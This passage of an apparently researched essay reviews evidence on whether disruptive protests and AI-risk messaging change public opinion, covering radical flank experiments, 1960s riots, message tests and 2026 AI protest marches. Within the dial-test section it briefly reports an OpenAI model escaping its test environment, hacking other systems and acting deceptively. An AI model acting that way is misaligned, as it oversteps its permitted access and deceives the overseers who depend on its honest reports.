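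The share of people willing to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7 to 11.3 percent. This could easily be chance, because the researchers tested several outcomes and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Even if the rise was real, what caused it would still be an open question.

Support for the goals didn't fall in the surveys, but the protests may still have had an effect that the surveys missed. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, and fuel prices were high. If the war was making Britons keener to give up oil, it could have hidden a loss of support caused by the protests, and if it was making them want more British oil, it could have hidden a gain. The war also drew news coverage away from the protests. At their peak, Google searches for Just Stop Oil were only 3 percent of the peak for Extinction Rebellion, so too few people may have been paying attention for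 a backlash to occur.

One reader of the report suggested that a backlash might take longer than a few days to appear. Social Change Lab replied that at least some sign of it should have appeared at the height of the disruption. Its later research on animal rights supports that reply. *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* describes an experiment in which disruptive protests worsened people's attitudes to animals in the short term, but another of the group's studies suggests that the harm fades.

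A group can also get what it wants while almost everyone dislikes it. Grist, an environmental news site, cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked roads to demand that the government insulate the country's homes. The campaign was very unpopular, but in 2022 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, drew up plans to insulate thousands of homes. Heating bills were soaring that year, though, which gave him a good reason to do so even without the protests.

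### The radical flank effect

Disruptive protesters might also help their cause by making other campaigners look reasonable. This is one form of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical groups change how much support its moderate groups get. The effect can be positive, if the moderates benefit from the contrast, or negative, if people blame them for what the radicals do.

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in a study of donations to seven American civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). Haines argued that as some Black groups became more radical, white donors gave more to the moderate ones. But donations could also have risen because the whole movement was growing.

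In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about a group that either held peaceful demonstrations or used radical tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing streets with animal blood. They then all read the same description of a different, moderate animal rights group.

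Radical tactics by the other group raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25, but lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. An experiment on climate groups found a similar benefit for moderates, of about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Radical demands had much less effect than radical tactics. A group that wanted to end all human use of animals didn't reliably raise support for the moderates unless it also used radical tactics.

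Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favors a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. The contrast may be weaker for someone who hears about a blockade in March and gets a moderate group's leaflet in June. The French experiment found no radical flank effect.

The best-known evidence from a real campaign concerns Just Stop Oil, which spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov interviewed the same 1,415 people before and after for Social Change Lab. The share who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. The researchers published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026).

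The United Nations held its annual climate conference during the same two weeks, and news about it could have raised support for any environmental group. So the researchers checked whether support rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, and it did. But these people may have been following the news more closely, and so have heard more about the conference too. The researchers answer that news about the conference should then have made them more supportive of climate policy as well, and there was no sign of that. This is a fair answer but not a conclusive one, since the news might affect opinions of a group and of a policy differently.

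The survey may also have created some of the contrast by asking about a radical group and a moderate one together. The moderates' gain didn't clearly help the cause, since people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were, if anything, slightly less supportive of climate policy. There were weak signs that the blockade turned people who already disliked Friends of the Earth against climate policy and made those who liked the group more supportive.

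German news coverage shows a similar division. Mayrhofer and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight news outlets. After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads, articles were more favorable to the moderate group Fridays for Future. Reader comments were also more favorable at left-leaning outlets, but less favorable at right-leaning ones. These patterns disappeared over longer periods. People who comment on news articles probably have stronger opinions than most readers, so the division among the general public may be smaller.

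### Riots and the 1968 election

The best evidence on how violence changes a protest's effect comes from the United States in the 1960s. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied how protests led by Black Americans affected the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He compared counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties farther away. In mostly white counties, the Democratic vote share was about 1.6 percentage points higher near nonviolent protests and 2.2 to 5.4 points lower near violent ones.

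Wasow matched counties on features such as population and race, but the counties may still have differed in other ways, because organizers chose where to march. They picked Selma, Alabama, partly because it was near television stations.

Wasow also used a natural experiment to study violence. After an assassin killed Martin Luther King Jr. on April 4, 1968, there were 137 violent protests, about 95 percent of them within a week. Rain kept some people at home. Using only the differences in violence caused by rain, Wasow estimated that a nearby violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points that November. Rain in the days before the assassination didn't predict the vote, and neither did rain later in April, when there was little violence to prevent.

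The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. When Wasow compared counties after the same riots without using rainfall, he found a drop of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. He also ran placebo tests on just two other periods, while the Earth Day study tested hundreds of days, so it is harder to rule out that the weather happened to line up with regional politics.

He couldn't use rain to test the effect of nonviolent protests, because his data included only 18 of them in the four weeks after the assassination. So the evidence that riots hurt the Democrats is stronger than the evidence that peaceful protests helped them.

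Wasow then tested whether Richard Nixon won because of the riots. He simulated the election 10,000 times without them, cautiously assuming that they had lowered the Democratic vote share by about 2 points, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, won about 75 percent of the time. But Wasow also assumed that every vote Humphrey regained would have come from Nixon. If some had come from George Wallace, the segregationist third-party candidate, Humphrey would have gained less ground on Nixon.

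Violent protests can draw attention to the wrong issue. The *New York Times* ran more and longer articles about protests in which protesters were violent, and placed them closer to the front page. But newspapers wrote about these protests largely in terms of riots and looting, while they wrote about nonviolent ones largely in terms of rights, even when the police attacked the marchers. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963, a year of large nonviolent protests. In August 1967, after a summer of riots, 41 percent named crime, riots and similar problems.

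Nobody planned the April 1968 riots as a campaign. More than 750 protests turned violent in the period Wasow studied, and he accepts that fewer might have had a different effect or none. Ryan Enos, a political scientist, warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and came at a time of extreme racial tension. Enos and two colleagues found an exception in Los Angeles, where a violent protest led some residents to vote and raised support for certain education measures.

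### Civil disobedience and violence over AI

Campaigners against AI companies disagree about whether to break the law. PauseAI keeps its protests legal and doesn't endorse civil disobedience. It wants anyone to feel able to join, and some people would hesitate if it encouraged them to break the law.

Stop AI, a small San Francisco group that wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, uses nonviolent civil disobedience. In 2024 and 2025 its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them. Blocking an office may annoy the public less than blocking a road, because it mainly inconveniences people who work there. Social Change Lab suggests that, for the same reason, Just Stop Oil's blockades of oil depots put off fewer people than its motorway blockade. In YouGov's American survey, 67 percent called sit-ins acceptable, but 64 percent called it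 unacceptable for protesters to lock themselves to structures.

On April 10, 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He had written online about the risk of human extinction from AI, and officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police arrested two more people over a separate attack on the house, then released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to the first man.

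The accused man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment, and others in AI safety quickly condemned the attack too. But many social media users made approving jokes, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. Transformer compares this reaction to the online admiration for the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024.

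The jokes are poor evidence of public opinion, because people appalled by an attack seldom post jokes about it. In YouGov's survey, which began less than three weeks later, 86 percent of respondents said it was unacceptable to threaten political figures with violence, and 5 percent said it was acceptable. Altman isn't a politician, and some people may judge threats against executives less harshly, but probably not enough to make approval common.

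The attack doesn't seem to have greatly changed how Americans see AI itself, since Quinnipiac's results on whether AI will do more harm than good hardly moved between March and September. But that question wasn't about AI's critics, whom an attack would be most likely to discredit, and six months of other news could have hidden a small effect.

The radical flank effect, in which violence by one person makes lawful groups look moderate, seems unlikely to help campaigners much. Participants in the experiments knew exactly which group had done what, but few Americans could tell PauseAI from Stop AI. A news report that mentions the man's messages also makes it easy to associate him with PauseAI. Social Change Lab thinks the positive effect may depend on a large movement whose factions people can already tell apart.

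Extreme protests may also hurt AI campaigners more than campaigners on older issues. Willer and his colleagues think an extreme protest is unlikely to change people's views on a long-debated issue such as abortion. Most people have thought much less about extinction from AI, so their views may depend more on what they think of the people who warn about it. Someone already embarrassed to voice this fear could become more embarrassed if it reminds listeners of an attack.

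Critics sometimes argue that warnings of extinction encourage violence. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about destroying AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

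Transformer replies that decades of warnings about climate change haven't led to many attacks on oil executives, and that organized politics gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is reassuring but imperfect, since climate campaigners seldom say that a few companies could kill everyone within years. Still, that belief doesn't justify violence. Attacking an executive is wrong, wouldn't stop several companies from building the same systems, and could easily turn people against those trying to stop the companies lawfully.

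## Which warnings about AI change minds

No published experiment seems to have measured how seeing a protest against AI companies changes people's views. Researchers could easily run one by randomly assigning people to see a news report of a march, the marchers' arguments as plain text, or an unrelated story. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of seeing alarmed people, apart from anything they said.

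Researchers have tested the arguments instead. Their experiments can at least help campaigners decide what to write on their placards.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

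Messages about jobs and children scored highest. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, followed by inequality, mental health and, last, existential risk. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Forcing people to choose between messages ranks them well, because people can't call them all compelling, but it doesn't show whether any of them works. The ranking would look the same whether the jobs messages got 2 people in 1,000 to sign a petition and the extinction messages got 1, or the numbers were 200 and 100. The study had no control group, and participants were only predicting what would move them. In the team's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

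Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings about extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The first explanation also fits their results poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, yet did better.

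The order may differ in other countries or have changed since October 2025. In Britain, *Persuasion with Precision*, a May 2026 report by the consultancy Teneo, found that the public worried more about safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control than about jobs. But worrying about fraud is very different from worrying about extinction, and people don't always act on what worries them most.

### From agreeing to signing

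A much larger experiment found no sign that a warning about jobs makes people more willing to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the fall of 2024. They preregistered the study, recording their plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity. The balanced statement combined the two.

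Of the people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but had no clear effect on the share who said they would sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered the share who said they would sign by about 3 points. The paper's subtitle says that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization, but that finding comes only from the optimistic and balanced statements.

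People also did much less than they said they would. Almost 43 percent said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent signed the real one on Change.org linked at the end of the survey. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so they can't rule out that the warning produced a few more. When they surveyed 2,991 people again a couple of months later, the effect on support for intervention had disappeared.

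The experiment may have underestimated the effect of warnings. Every participant, including those who read no statement, had just answered questions about how AI would affect employment, so they may already have been thinking about job losses. People might also respond better to a worried coworker than to an imaginary politician. But the gap between 43 and 3 percent is a good reason to distrust rankings of messages based on what people say they would do.

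### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object that warnings of extinction draw attention away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments in 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and 1,500 were from Britain. Randomly assigned groups read five headlines, each with a short text below it, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

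The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's length. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale for the same question, the increase was about half as large relative to the scale and could have been due to chance.

The only sign that warnings about catastrophe distract people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be chance. In the first, headlines about catastrophe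 made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms.

Participants thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. They probably didn't believe that biased software matters as much as a disaster for all of humanity. They may not have been picturing the disaster, or a ten-point scale may be too short to express the difference.

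A person can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but a legislative committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to extinction can't use it to discuss deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible.

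Trippenbach and colleagues hope that attention to present harms will lead to measures that also help against catastrophic ones. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

### Frightening words and frightening content

Writers often describe AI systems as thinking or deciding, and critics complain that this misleads the public about what the systems are. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested on 815 Americans whether such wording changes people's views. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either the language models behind chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. They got, at random, a version with human-like wording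 or one without it. For example, some read that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made almost no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including whom people blame when AI causes harm and whether they expect AI to replace teachers. The evidence favored no effect on 12 of these and was unclear on the other.

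Another 97 people read three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence for the first change is very strong, with a likelihood ratio of about 147,000, compared with 37 for the second. These ratios measure how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change was. The testing result is also weaker than it looks, because people answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the change may have come from the questions.

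Although the articles were about catastrophe, the researchers couldn't tell whether readers became more likely to expect humans to lose control of AI. With only 97 readers, they could have missed a modest change. Or the articles may mainly have given people a worse opinion of AI in general.

### A talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median stated probability of existential catastrophe, which covered human extinction and similarly permanent disempowerment, rose from 50 to 70 percent. Respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

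The change in the median exaggerates how far people moved. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted 40–60 percent as 50 and 60–80 percent as 70, so someone whose estimate went from 59 to 61 percent would count as having moved 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

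People who knew less about the subject moved further.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if people were responding to arguments they hadn't heard before, or if newcomers were more easily swayed by a confident speaker. The fall among the self-described experts comes from just two people.

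The audience had chosen to spend an evening on Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey. So the results can show that the event changed what some interested people said, but not how it would affect a random American. That person might be harder to persuade, or easier, since they would probably start from a lower estimate.

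The results also leave out 40 audience members who answered only the first survey, and unconvinced people may have been more likely to skip the second. If those 40 didn't change their minds, the average increase among everyone who took the first survey was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The lack of a control group matters less here than it would in a study lasting months, because the event took about an hour and the news can't explain the change. But people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he would like, even anonymously, and an hour's thought might change some people's estimates whoever was speaking. The organizers could have tested this by putting a random half of those who signed up on a waiting list and surveying both halves a month after the talk. That would also have shown whether the effect lasted.

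### Earlier surveys, and what happens when someone argues back

Before-and-after surveys from 2023 found similar changes. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed news articles and videos to 500 American and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

That April the group surveyed 300 Americans about a moratorium, shortly after an open letter called for one. The share who wanted AI companies to pause training systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months rose from 24 to 39 percent. Support for the government imposing a pause if the companies didn't act rose from 22 to 35 percent. Support for the companies pausing reached 54 percent in the surveys that used CNN and CNBC interviews, but fell in one that used Fox News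 coverage. Existential Risk Observatory had only 50 people in each survey, so the 54 percent figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. The surveys also had no control group and are too old to show how people would react now.

In most of these studies people heard only the warning, but outside a study they will often hear someone dismiss it too. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey that tested several arguments for AI risk on the American public. About 570 people took part, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. Their estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3 percent when they saw no counterarguments, but when they did see counterarguments, they lowered their estimates more often than they raised them.

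AI Impacts calls this a casual little survey, and its format may have affected the results, since answers also depended on whether people typed a number or moved a slider. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and still became more worried, but Soares was there to respond to them, whereas the survey's counterarguments went unanswered.

### Experts as messengers

If people judge danger partly by watching others, alarm among experts should be especially persuasive. In May 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

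When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the 2023 statement, 59 percent agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. This doesn't show that the signatures persuaded anybody. To test that, a pollster would have to show a random half of the sample the statement with the signatories' names, and the other half the statement alone. Nobody seems to have done this for the 2023 statement or for the letter that AI company employees published in July 2026.

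In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities asked 342 people who disagreed with the statement to explain why. Thirty-six percent said other problems mattered more, and many of them mentioned climate change. Twenty-three percent said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22 percent said it wasn't a threat yet. Only 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war may have reduced support for the statement, since people could accept that AI is dangerous and still reject the comparison. Younger people were especially likely to say that other problems mattered more. But people don't always know why they disagree, and someone who finds the whole idea silly may say that climate change is urgent because that seems more polite.

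Expert opinion is also less persuasive when experts disagree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus raised their support for beneficial uses of AI. So scientists can influence what people think about AI, at least when the message is positive. But campaigners can't honestly claim a consensus on extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that even experts are often skeptical of research on catastrophic risks. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers nearly the same question as the Harvard survey, and the median answer was 5 percent. Campaigners can say that many experts see a real chance of disaster, but listeners who look further will find experts who disagree.

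In the AI Impacts survey, the argument from expert opinion was the least persuasive. The most persuasive arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example because technology moves too fast.

### An incident instead of a famous name

Warnings from well-known executives also had mixed results in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The first round of focus groups heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

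In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three names with a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the change made the message considerably more persuasive and made catastrophic risks seem plausible to people who would otherwise have thought them far-fetched.

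This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because the firm rewrote other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The result also may not apply to warnings from independent scientists, since Musk, Altman and Amodei run AI companies. But if the result holds up, it counts against Grace's view that a change in who is worried alarms people more than a change in the technology, because a machine's behavior seems to have persuaded people whom famous names had not.

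### Changing only the messenger

One randomized experiment changed the messenger while keeping the message much the same, but it was about AI's effect on the environment, not extinction. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a positive text, a negative text or no text. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist. People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and those given no text averaged 8.5.

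The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised it by about 20 points in both cases. The negative text also slightly increased support for regulating AI companies, by 5 points on another 200-point scale. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes measured, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it.

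Expertise may still matter, because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so people in both cases were hearing from scientists, directly or secondhand. A better test would compare a scientist with someone who has no expertise, such as an actor. The messenger might also matter more for warnings about extinction than for warnings about electricity use, since readers can easily picture a data center using a lot of electricity but have no way to check whether a future AI could kill them.

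The negative text was only about the environment, but it also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity in general by 10.5 points. Worrying about one harm from AI seems to have made people worry about others, much as the headlines about catastrophe increased concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment.

Trippenbach and colleagues came closest to testing social proof. Some of their messages described a risk, while others appealed to consensus or to what other people think. Among messages about jobs and children, those that described the risk did better. But the study asked people which message would move them, which is a poor way to test social proof because few people like to think they follow a crowd.

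## AI protests from 2023 to 2026 and the polls around them

No experiment has tested whether protests against AI companies change opinion, so the best available evidence comes from comparing polls taken before and after the largest marches. Because the marches have been small and AI has been in the news for many other reasons, it is easier to rule out a large effect this way than to detect a small one.

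### From two people to several hundred

PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until someone knows how to make them safe. It began protesting in 2023. Only two people came to its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). One of them was Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK.

That October, PauseAI and its allies called protests in seven places across six countries. Their invitation, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, argued that turning up in person shows concern "in a way that humans instinctively understand", and that donations and research can't replace it. More protests followed in May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reports that about 20 people came to the one in London.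 In New York, the journalist Garrison Lovely saw most passers-by ignore the protest. Those who stopped were supportive, and their most common objection was that doom was inevitable. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a London protest in summer 2025 still drew only a few dozen people.

The first AI protest march to draw several hundred people took place in London on February 28, 2026, and went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI UK organized it with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against harms AI is already causing. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) asked the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer's account of marching, describes the mood as thoughtful and the placards as not anti-technology.

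A group called Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco in March and again on July 11. Its leader, Michaël Trazzi, had earlier gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. According to Financial Express, the group's only demand is that the head of every major AI company commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. Signs at the July march ranged from "AI is a weapon of mass destruction" to "Stop slop". Hunter (2026), a local photographer, put the crowd in the hundreds in *Photos*. Police closed streets for the marchers, according to *San Francisco*, a report in the German left-wing paper rf-news. A month later, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, and the protest ended in arrests (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

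In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a student, Laiba Rehman, who helped organize an emergency protest in response. She has put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. Her decision is evidence that she sincerely believes this, since she will be worse off if she is wrong.

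On September 17, Stop the AI Race marched again in San Francisco during Dreamforce, a large technology conference. The marchers asked the city to declare an AI state of emergency and asked employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). One organizer had told KTVU, a local television station, that politicians and company heads were starting to move, but that they needed "a groundswell of public support" (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). KTVU's later version of the story, by Torrez (2026) under the same title, put the turnout at about two dozen.

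London had two more marches before the end of the year, both to Downing Street. PauseAI UK led the first on November 21, with placards such as "Just don't build AGI", according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). The marchers who spoke to a reporter for Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, mostly talked about extinction. Pull the Plug led the second on December 5, with giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. More than 30 groups supported it, including Amnesty International UK, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). Omni's *Hundratals demonstrerar* reports that several hundred people also gathered in Stockholm at about the same time.

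### How many people came

Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, and ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) both put the November march at about 1,000 people, well above most counts reported at the time. Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) covers the December march. The table shows how much the counts vary.

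| March in 2026 | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| London, February 28 | about 300 at the busiest point | Transformer |
| | more than 300 | PauseAI |
| | 500 over the whole day | Pull the Plug |
| | "thousands" | a marcher writing for Extinction Rebellion UK |
| San Francisco, March | nearly 200 | Michaël Trazzi, the organizer |
| San Francisco, July 11 | about 350 | rf-news |
| | about 400 | Financial Express |
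| San Francisco, September 17 | about two dozen | Torrez |
| | "dozens" | Africanews |
| London, November 21 | "hundreds" | Anews and Yeni Şafak |
| | about 1,000 | Mills and ETV Bharat |
| London, December 5 | "hundreds" | Anews and LaPresse |

Some of these figures are compatible. A march with 300 people at its busiest could involve 500 over the day if some go home before others arrive for the discussion afterwards. "Thousands" doesn't fit any of the other counts. The figure of 1,000 for November may come from the organizers, since Mills gives it alongside PauseAI's description of the march as its largest.

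The uncertainty matters because organizers emphasize the growth. Miller told Foot that the numbers had followed "an exponential curve". Growth from 300 people in February to 1,000 in November would mean that turnout doubled about every five months, but if only 600 came in November, it took almost nine months to double. About half of the February marchers had also come through Pull the Plug, so the number marching for a pause may have grown faster than total turnout, whichever November count is right.

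In San Francisco, turnout doubled between March and July, then fell to a few dozen in September, when AI was getting heavy news coverage. The July march was on a Saturday and the September one on a Thursday morning, which may explain most of the drop. Turnout depends on the day, the weather and how hard the organizers worked, so it's a poor measure of how worried a city's residents are.

These crowds are small even for a young movement. Four hundred people is about 0.05 percent of San Francisco's population, and AI protesters should find it easiest to draw a crowd there. The Tea Party rallies of 2009 drew an average of 0.16 percent of a county's residents, about three times that share.

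### An alliance with one demand and many reasons

People who fear extinction and people who object to AI's present harms used to campaign separately, and some of them accused each other of drawing attention to the wrong problem. PauseAI advertised the February march in London as the first by a coalition of AI activist groups. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organization, told the marchers that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

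Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction and other speakers about other harms. One academic, who had won a lawsuit against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. A picture-book illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Afterwards people discussed their fears in small groups, where the organizers encouraged them to disagree.

The alliance brings unlikely people to a march about extinction. The marchers Transformer's reporter asked hadn't been following that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In Lohmann's model of protest, turnout by such people is more informative than turnout by committed activists.

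But a legislator has more trouble telling what a mixed crowd wants. If companies paid illustrators for their work, some of the marchers might go home, although the risk of extinction would be the same. If companies stopped training new systems, illustrators could still lose commissions to the existing ones. A government could therefore split the alliance by giving one side what it wants.

There are already signs of strain. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono, who attended in February, complained that the speakers had hyped AI by talking about how powerful it would become, and thought this the worst possible basis for a popular movement. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug's invitation to the December march, lists complaints about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment but doesn't mention extinction. A bookkeeper on that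 march told ETV Bharat that AI was taking jobs, land and water while a few people got rich. But some of the placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", so worries about extinction still appear alongside the other complaints at protests.

### What the polls did

Most Britons wanted strict limits on AI before protests for them had drawn more than a few dozen people. In the fall of 2023, *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reported a YouGov poll for the campaign group Control AI in which 74 percent thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities and 60 percent supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Control AI paid for the poll, so its wording may have favored these answers. But protests can't explain such large majorities, since PauseAI had barely started and only about 20 people came to its London protest the following spring.

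Polls that repeated the same questions during 2026 found little change in Americans' general views of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares separate samples interviewed in February and March and in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be chance. In the second survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, statistically unchanged from the first. Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September in whether Americans think AI will do more harm than good in their own lives.

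Quinnipiac's result is more surprising, because by late September Americans had heard about researchers quitting in alarm and AI systems hacking companies. Perhaps the question was poorly suited to detecting new fears about AI, since someone can start to fear extinction and still think a chatbot is useful at work.

In Britain, worry does seem to have risen. YouGov described Britons as increasingly worried in September, after a week of warnings and about two months before the largest march, so the march can't have caused that rise. It looks more like worry led to protest. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days of the warnings. If 20,000 signed up and 1,000 marched in November, at most one in 20 of the new supporters came, which resembles the gap between saying you would sign a petition and signing it.

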